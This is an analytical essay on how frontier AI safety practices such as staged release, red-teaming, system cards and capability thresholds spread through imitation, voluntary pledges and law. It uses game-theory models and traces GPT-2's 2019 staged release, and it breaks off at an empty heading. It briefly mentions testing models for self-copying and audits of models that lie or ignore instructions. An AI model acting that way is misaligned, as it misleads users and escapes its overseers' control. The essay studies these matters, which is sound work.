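# Which AI Safety Norms Arose by Imitation, Which by Agreement, and Which Held

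## What counts as a safety norm, and how its origin can be traced

AI safety norms are practices that most leading AI companies follow, and expect one another to follow, to reduce the harm their models might do. They mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Four practices have become common among the companies that build them. In a staged release, a company gives access to a model in steps, by model size, user group or function, so it can learn about risks before the next step. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model cause harm or fail, to find its weaknesses. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with building a biological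 weapon, at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards or stop.

Individual companies started some of these practices alone, and rivals copied them. Companies later promised several of the practices to governments, and by 2026 legislatures had made some of them legal duties. Practices that companies agreed to may outlast those they merely copied. Or origin may matter little, and a practice may last when it is easy to keep up, when outsiders can see a lapse, or when somebody outside the company can punish one. Testing these explanations requires a clear definition of a norm and a way to trace when and how each practice began.

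### Habits, conventions, norms and commitments

Companies can behave alike for different reasons. A company is following a habit if it tests its models before launch because its engineers have always done so, and would continue whatever its rivals did.

The standard account of convention is the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in detail. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms and expects the others to, everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform, and a different rule would have worked as well. All of this is common knowledge. Driving on the right qualifies, since a driver who switches to the left while everyone else keeps right risks a crash. Most safety practices seem not to qualify, because a company that skips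 a month of testing while its rivals test may benefit by launching first. The layout of a system card is perhaps a convention, but the practice of publishing one is not.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked respondents where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if no place or time had been arranged. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Rivals with conflicting interests can also settle on whatever stands out. Schelling's example is the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War, which he regarded as a largely tacit agreement. Each side can recognize "no gas" as a rule without discussion, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement must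 differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. If that carries over to AI, companies could hold one another to "publish a system card" without ever discussing it, but would struggle to do the same for "test thoroughly". If a norm spread only by example, companies might then keep up its outward form while doing less of the work behind it.

Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adds obligation. In her account, people prefer to follow a social norm if, and only if, they believe both that enough of the relevant group follows it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). A convention needs only the empirical expectation. So for a practice shared by several companies to be a safety norm, the companies must also expect it of one another,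 and a company that stops must expect some kind of reproach.

Bicchieri also observes that people treat the norms they have learned as default rules, which they apply without much thought until conforming requires too much sacrifice. Years of compliance that required no sacrifice are therefore weak evidence that a norm is strong. A norm's usefulness may help explain why it lasts, but it does not explain how the norm arose.

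A game in Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) shows where a norm's origin could matter. Two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. If they differ, the friendly player gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. Each does best by matching the other, so both matching outcomes are stable, and culture or past experience settles which one a group reaches. Suppose that being friendly means keeping up a safety practice, and that the payoff for dropping it while a rival keeps it up rises from 40 to 60 because the lead at stake has grown. Mutual friendliness is then no longer stable, however it began. Origin can decide which of two stable outcomes companies reach, but it cannot by itself keep them there once the payoffs have changed.

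A commitment is a stated promise. It does not show that a norm exists, because the company may never act on it. A company can also follow a norm for years without promising anything. Legal norms are also distinct, and Bicchieri describes them as explicit, mandatory rules that the state lays down, with formal penalties for breaking them.

### Five routes by which a practice spreads

Sorting AI safety norms into tacit norms and explicit agreements leaves out one of the most common kinds of document in the field. A tacit norm spreads by example, imitation or signaling, without a text that companies have jointly accepted. An explicit agreement is a text that several companies have accepted, such as a pledge to a government or a joint statement.

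A unilateral policy is a written promise that one company publishes and can revise alone. The main examples are frontier safety frameworks, which set out a company's capability thresholds and what it will do on reaching them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists both in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment when a developer's safeguards fall short, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework may contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if rivals lack a comparable one. Such a clause is close to a written version of Bicchieri's conditional preference, because it makes the promise depend explicitly on what other companies do, although none of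 them has signed it.

Schelling doubted that tacit and explicit bargaining are separate, and described gradations between them. The July 2023 pledge to the White House is somewhat mixed in this way. OpenAI republished the text on its website with its own introduction, presenting it as commitments that it and other leading labs were making in a process the White House coordinated. The text therefore served as both an agreement with a government and a statement of one company's policy.

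It works better to separate five routes by which a safety norm can arise. Companies may imitate a rival's practice without writing anything down. One company may write the practice into its own policy. Several companies may sign a joint statement of their own. A government may broker a pledge, with officials convening the companies and announcing the text. A legislature may make the practice a legal duty.

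Most practices spread by more than one of these routes. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that companies introduced frontier safety frameworks themselves, and that government and industry then recognized their importance in a pledge at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers' frameworks, adds that legislation now uses the frameworks as a source and point of reference. The same practice could therefore be classed as one company's idea or as a legal duty, depending on whether one looked only at its first year or only at the laws.

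Similar behavior is also poor evidence of imitation, because organizations can become alike for other reasons. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three pressures that make organizations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from outside bodies, such as governments, on which the organizations depend. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy one another, and is most likely when goals are ambiguous and the technology is uncertain. Normative pressure comes from shared professional training and standards, which is a narrower sense of "normative" than Bicchieri's.

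All three processes plausibly act on AI companies. Nobody has settled how to test a frontier model, so companies are more likely to copy one another. Red-teaming was an established method in computer security long before companies applied it to language models, so two companies that hired security specialists could both have adopted it without either copying the other. A company may also start publishing risk reports because officials have asked for them.

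### Tracing a practice and judging whether it lasted

There are six events to look for in the history of each practice: the first use by an AI company, the first imitation, the first written promise, the first joint text, the first legal duty, and the first test in which following the practice required a sacrifice. These may occur in a different order, and some practices lack one or more.

The first imitator is usually the hardest to identify. A second company doing the same thing later is not enough to show imitation, for the reasons DiMaggio and Powell give. Better evidence would be a public reference to the earlier company, a borrowed format, or staff who moved from one company to the other. Written promises are easier to date, but a promise may come years after the practice it describes, in which case it mostly records an existing norm.

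A practice is first tested when a company would have lost time, money or its lead over rivals by keeping it. This test carries the most weight, because until then a norm looks the same from outside as a habit that is easy to keep. The practice held if companies kept it as thoroughly as before, thinned if they kept the form with less substance, and was dropped if they abandoned it.

Suppose a company is rushing to release a model and its system card is not ready. If it delays the launch until the card covers the same range of tests as the last one, the practice has held. If it publishes the card on time with half the tests missing, or publishes a full card weeks after releasing the model, the practice has thinned. Thinning is easy to miss because readers have to compare the new card with the old one to notice it. It is even easier to miss if the company rewrote its policy beforehand, because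 its conduct will match its current promise, so the company's conduct should be compared with what it used to do.

### The two main pledges

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the announcement, which the policy archive AGORA preserves as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the President and Vice President had convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and the administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments.

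The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments:

1. red-team models, with both internal and external testers
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
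5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for instance by watermarking
6. publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with large social problems such as disease and climate change

Some of these are fairly specific. Red-teaming must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Public reports must include a company's safety evaluations, except for dangerous details, and the results of adversarial testing. It is hard to imagine a company breaking some of the others, especially the eighth.

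The commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model just short of the frontier without the red-teaming or reporting promises applying to it. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

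The commitments had no enforcement mechanism. The law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described them as non-binding. An Associated Press report, reposted by Crooks and Liars (2023), noted that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". The revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps the same eight headings but changes the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own best model. This made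 sense because several of the new signers were not building frontier models, so the July wording would have bound them to very little. The revision also gave companies more leeway by requiring them to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen initial signatories. All seven original White House companies signed, as did Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which brought in companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. More organizations had joined by February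 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul signatories restated the eight White House items as existing best practice, and each also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, a commitment with no close equivalent in the White House text.

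Yet under the pledge, each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The pledge created no inspector or penalty. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

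A joint written pledge covered red-teaming and public reporting from July 2023, and another covered capability thresholds from May 2024. Neither pledge includes staged release, which makes it the closest of the four practices to a purely tacit norm.

### Main events, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event | Route |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of its language model GPT-2 and releases it in steps until November | One company's practice |
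| April 2022 | OpenAI publishes a system card with its image generator DALL-E 2 | One company's practice |
| July 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House commitments | Government-brokered pledge |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies accept a revised version | Government-brokered pledge |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Unilateral policy |
| May 2024 | Sixteen organizations accept the Seoul commitments | Government-brokered pledge |
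| February 2025 | The summit in France marks the deadline for publishing frameworks | Government-brokered pledge |
| August 2025 | The European Union's AI Act begins to apply to general-purpose models | Law |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks | Law |

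## Why companies follow costly practices their rivals could drop

Suppose two AI companies each spend a month testing every new model before launch. If both continue, each earns 3, in whatever unit it cares about. If both stop, each earns 2, because more accidents drive customers away from both. If only one stops, it launches earlier and earns 4, while the other loses business to it and earns 1.

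| | Rival follows the practice | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company follows it | 3 | 1 |
| Company drops it | 4 | 2 |

In a single round, a company does better by dropping the practice, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps testing, the company earns 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing. If the rival stops, the company earns 2 by stopping and 1 by continuing. So both stop and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players, by contrast, a player who expects the other to be friendly does best by being friendly too.

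The simplest solution is an outside reward for following the practice. A company gains exactly 1 by dropping the practice, whatever its rival does, so any reward above 1 for following it reverses the choice. With a reward of 1.5, a company earns 4.5 by following and 4 by dropping if its rival follows, and 2.5 by following and 2 by dropping if its rival doesn't. The reward could come from customers, recruits or regulators, and a fine of the same size for dropping the practice would work equally well. The two companies don't need an agreement or trust in each other, but whoever gives the reward must be able to tell which company follows the practice.

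*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology that they might not have.

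### What changes when the game repeats

AI companies launch models repeatedly, so if one company drops a practice now, a rival may drop it at the next launch. How much this matters to the company depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 at the next launch. The factor is low if the company is impatient or thinks the rivalry may end before then.

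Suppose each company follows the practice until the other drops it, and then drops it for good, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. If δ is the discount factor, following forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Dropping the practice now brings 4 once and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Following is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, which means δ must be at least 1/2.

That assumes the rival notices a breach immediately. If a breach stays hidden for four rounds, the company that drops the practice earns 4 in each of those rounds before its income falls to 2. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.84. A costlier practice also requires a higher δ, because a company saves more by dropping it. The table below gives the lowest discount factor at which following the practice is still worthwhile.

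| Earnings of a company that drops the practice alone | Rival notices after one round | Rival notices after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Easy practices whose absence is obvious should last longer than demanding practices that outsiders cannot see. This should hold whether companies copied the practice from each other or signed a pledge to follow it. Anyone can see on launch day that a system card is missing, but few people outside a company can tell that its testers had three days instead of three weeks. Companies will therefore probably keep publishing system cards for some time after cutting back the testing behind them.

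Patience makes cooperation possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it, since both companies will drop the practice if each expects the other to. As in Myerson's game, how the practice began could still matter by determining what the companies initially expect of each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied delay in a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to advance their AI, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as capabilities outrun safety. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint however quickly each learns what the other is doing. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can last only if each firm sees the other's internal progress within a certain maximum delay, because a firm that speeds up unseen builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds. When the risk is high enough, restraint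 can survive any delay, because a firm that races endangers its own profits. The model is about the pace of development rather than testing or publication, but the delay has the same effect as the four hidden rounds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

Faster AI progress could also weaken a norm, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. In the example, this amounts to a lower discount factor. A company that thinks the next launch or two will decide who leads the industry has little reason to care what its rival does ten rounds from now.

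Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to each other in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 participants who played a simplified AI race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

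The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers found all of these patterns in exploratory work after their main predictions had failed, and individuals in a short game are a rough stand-in for companies. Still, the response to an opponent's last move is roughly what a grim trigger requires, and it fits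 Bicchieri's claim that people follow a norm on condition that others do.

### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its theory of how good practices spread a race to the top. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring them about at other companies. His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) is recruiting. Some candidates choose Anthropic because it is known for some practice X, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few do, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

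In the example, recruits supply the reward, which has to be worth more than 1, and rivals imitate X to win it. The theory also implies that recruiting pressure may be better at spreading a practice than at keeping it thorough, a limit Amodei doesn't discuss. Recruits can only reward practices they know about, and companies publicize new practices far more than cuts to old ones.

Amodei has a stake in this theory because it credits the company he runs and helps justify that company's decision to build frontier models at all. His essay doesn't name the practices or the rivals that changed their minds. He concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

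His company has offered one example that outsiders can check. When Anthropic (2026) announced a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it listed a race to the top among the policy's original aims and counted it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with the companies responding to the same government pressure or outside advice.

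Independent evidence supports one step of the theory, that Anthropic wins recruits from its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. In August, Fortune (2026) reported newer data from the firm Zeki on research and advanced engineering staff. The ratio of arrivals to departures in 2025 was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta.

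None of these figures shows why anyone moved. A young, fast-growing company will have many more arrivals than departures whatever its safety practices, and its shares may look like a better bet. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire's researchers said some of the flow was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". The same research found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it hired between 2021 and early 2023 for at least two years. DeepMind had kept 78%, so Anthropic's reward for having the better safety reputation looks small. A survey asking candidates why they turned down offers would be much better evidence of their motives.

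Even candidates' own explanations might mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the dynamic usually does good, but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise the practice to seem a good cultural fit. Rivals could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. It would spread anyway, because only rivals' beliefs matter at that stage, but it might not last once they found that they lost few candidates by dropping it. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's efforts push other companies to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better practices, and that the practices at "the top" are still far from adequate.

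There is less evidence about customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This suggests that customers will sometimes reward a company for taking a stand. But a public fight with the military is far more visible than most of what a company does, and an extra week of red-teaming would probably not produce a similar surge. In the same article, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, said that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and argued that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

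Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, are even more indirect evidence. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, they showed that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially better aligned over 2025, while xAI was an exception. Competition for customers could have caused this even if no company imitated another's safety practices, because customers dislike models that lie to them or ignore instructions. If there was a race to the top, not every company took part.

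The theory is plausible, and there is decent evidence that Anthropic attracts its rivals' staff. But the evidence for the most important step, that a candidate's remark leads a rival to change its practice, is still mainly Amodei's word.

### Whether the prisoner's dilemma fits

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma requires every player to prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and Karnofsky thinks too many of them don't. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that some don't believe in the risks and others may not care about them. He said these players would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He argued much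 the same in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy.

A small change to the example shows what happens if he is right. If one company instead gets 3 when both drop the practice and 2 when both follow it, with its other payoffs unchanged, threatening to end cooperation will not deter it, because it prefers that both drop the practice. No discount factor, however high, makes following the practice its better choice. Outside rewards and penalties can still change its behavior, but they have to exceed 2 instead of 1.

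Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that the dilemma may have fitted better around 2019, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more worried about the technology. Karnofsky agreed that this was "directionally true" but doubted that restraint by the worried companies would have slowed the field much even then. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders might be more worried than they let on. Karnofsky said he would be very surprised if that were true of Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg.

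Some later evidence counts against Karnofsky's view. Fudenberg and Koh note that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support after Amodei called for slower frontier development in September 2026. But voicing support required little sacrifice, and it doesn't show that any of them would give up a lead. Karnofsky also has an interest in the question. If the race is not a coordination problem, working for a company that takes part in it is easier to defend, and his wife's position as co-founder and president of Anthropic gives him a large financial stake in its success.

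Karnofsky's argument is most convincing for a pause, the costliest practice. It is much weaker for system cards, because a company that thinks the risks are exaggerated might still publish one if its customers expect it. Karnofsky also hopes that Anthropic can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to adopt. Companies' incentives may differ from one practice to another, so the dilemma is probably a good model of only some safety norms.

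### What a signed text could add

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the example. A company is more likely to follow a practice if it gains more when both companies follow it (the 3), loses less when it follows alone (the 1), gains less when it drops the practice alone (the 4), and expects a worse result when both drop it (the 2). The fifth is trust, meaning how likely the company thinks its rival is to follow.

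In a single round of the example, trusting its rival gives a company no reason to follow the practice. If the rival follows with probability p, following is worth 1 + 2p on average and dropping is worth 2 + 2p, so dropping is better by 1 even if the company is certain its rival will follow. If a penalty cuts the payoff for dropping alone from 4 to 2.5, following becomes the better choice when p is above two-thirds, the same threshold as in Myerson's game. Reassurance between companies therefore helps only after something else has reduced the gain from dropping the practice alone.

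A signed text could provide a focal point in Schelling's sense. Companies willing to test their models but unsure how much testing their rivals regard as normal can all settle on the text's standard. Signing in public also lets each company know that the others have accepted the same words. Askell and colleagues think common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for getting cooperation started.

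A written agreement could also give the public a standard for blame. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so rivals would not know when to respond. A company might also fall short without meaning to. Journalists and employees can hold a company to a signed commitment much more easily than to an unwritten habit. How much this helps depends on the wording. The Seoul commitments give critics clear grounds to criticize a company for having no framework, but not for having a lax one, since companies set their own thresholds.

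Third, a text can set a deadline, which makes a breach visible in the round in which it happens. In the example, this lowers the discount factor needed from 0.84 to 0.50. When the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks arrived in February 2025, anyone could check who had met it.

A written agreement does not make the practice cheaper, and a company that drops the practice alone still earns 4 until somebody penalizes it. Askell and colleagues describe two older attempts at industry self-regulation. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the program and impose meaningful sanctions. Companies had agreed to take part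 in both programs, so agreement alone does not explain why one did better.

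## How staged release began, spread and returned

No pledge backed staged release, so it could spread only by example, and OpenAI set out to provide one. In 2018 it was developing GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. AI researchers at the time normally published a model's code and weights with the paper. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published the paper and the smallest version of GPT-2, but withheld three larger versions, the training data and much of the training code.

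| Release in 2019 | Size (number of weights) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper and some code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector that was right about 95% of the time |

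OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or post abuse automatically. Shevlane gives a second reason in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee told him that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic. The company expected that within about five years some models would be too dangerous to publish, and it wanted the field to start practicing. It also wanted to go first. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles as a possible use of their new model, and OpenAI's staff assumed that Google would release such models in the usual way.

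OpenAI apparently did not plan a staged release at first. In February it called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again in six months. It added the phrase "staged release" to the announcement in May, when it released the second version.

### What OpenAI learned between steps

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided potential abusers into amateurs, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. They found no large-scale misuse. Some people discussed misuse but showed little technical understanding, and such discussion had declined by the May release. Solaiman and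 colleagues also conceded that state-backed groups are very hard to observe, so the findings are reassuring mainly about amateurs and small-time spammers.

Four outside research groups studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible GPT-2's news stories were, and the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The University of Oregon group worked on bias, and the University of Texas group worked on detecting the model's text.

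It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the schedule. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November the Cornell team's credibility score for the largest version was 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release it. OpenAI also said it had kept to its original plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the field a complete test case. But the senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision. No finding visibly delayed a release, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stopped if the evidence had been bad.

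### Who followed and who published

The clearest imitator was Hugging Face, a company that then made conversational AI. It trained its own version of GPT-2 and wrote in May 2019 that it was aligning itself with OpenAI "in not releasing a bigger model until they do". In August, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a small version of its text generator. It thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news, but said it was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue.

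The Grover team is a more ambiguous case. Its researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built a model to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. In May they published the smaller versions and held back the largest. OpenAI counted this as an explicit adoption of its approach. But the team also published its training code and gave the largest model to researchers who asked by email, after little more than a web search on their names. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he did not consider the model dangerous and had held it back partly to avoid annoying people. The team released the largest version in September, two months before OpenAI released its own.

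Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and described how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself was probably not very harmful, but that the field needed a norm of letting developers take their time. Leahy immediately decided not to publish, because he did not want to become known as the first person to break such a norm. His replica later turned out to be much weaker than the original, so withholding it kept little from the public. His decision is still the best evidence in the episode that someone held back to respect a norm rather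 than because of the model's danger.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the size of the largest GPT-2 on August 22. They wanted to show that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for withholding it to work. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer toward a chosen style or subject.

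Salesforce made some effort to justify releasing its model. Its researchers argued that openness helps people build defenses and that scientists cannot be expected to restrain themselves, and a companion paper argued that a model's social effects depend mostly on what others do with it after release. The researchers also consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies. According to Shevlane, the staff supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential. This was a fairly limited safety review. But a year earlier, a company would have published such a model without any explanation, so OpenAI had at least created an expectation that companies would justify their releases.

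### Coordination, cost or lack of interest

On August 20, 2019, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the largest GPT-2, although several organizations had built the systems to train one or had discussed training larger ones. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". Two days later, Gokaslan and Cohen released a model of that size.

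Even before then, the observation was weaker than it sounds. It combines groups that could train such a model with groups that had only talked about it, and it does not give the sizes of the replicas. Six months is also not very long for a research group to reproduce a large model, so some groups may have been silent only because they were still working.

Cost does not explain much of the restraint. Shevlane estimated that the computing needed would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which was a lot for a student but trivial for a large company. Even students could avoid paying, because a Google program gave free computing to Leahy, who valued his share at about $43,000, and to the Brown pair, who used about $500,000 worth and wasted most of it on unsuccessful variations. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to give computing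 away, because researchers who trained such models on its chips would find it easier to keep using those chips. One part of Google was therefore helping people undercut OpenAI's staged release, yet in January 2020 Google researchers withheld the weights of their own chatbot, citing safety and bias among their reasons.

Lack of interest in releasing the models explains more. In August 2019, NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. The code helped sell NVIDIA's chips, and an OpenAI employee pointed out to Shevlane that the weights would have helped less with sales. Another said that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA therefore gave up little by following OpenAI, since it had little interest in releasing the weights. Hugging Face did not give up much more, because it expected OpenAI to publish the full model soon. One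 of its employees also told Shevlane that releasing first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2.

Some of it was still coordination. Leahy and AI21 doubted the danger but held back anyway, citing OpenAI's example or the norm itself. OpenAI also talked to replicators, and in March 2019 it helped the Partnership on AI organize a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether to check papers for possible misuse before publication, but did not agree on an answer. None of this produced a joint text, so the norm remained tacit, though much discussion supported it.

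The norm was much stronger among companies than in universities. Shevlane attributes this to internal review, public relations staff and policy teams, which let a company hold back a researcher's work. Universities have little such power over their staff, and more than half the papers at a typical AI conference came from universities. Staged release also depends more on everyone taking part than testing or system cards do. A company's tests are still useful if another company stops testing, but once one student publishes the weights, nobody can take them back, and everyone else's restraint loses most of its point. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months, and he calls it a partial success.

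### How researchers received it

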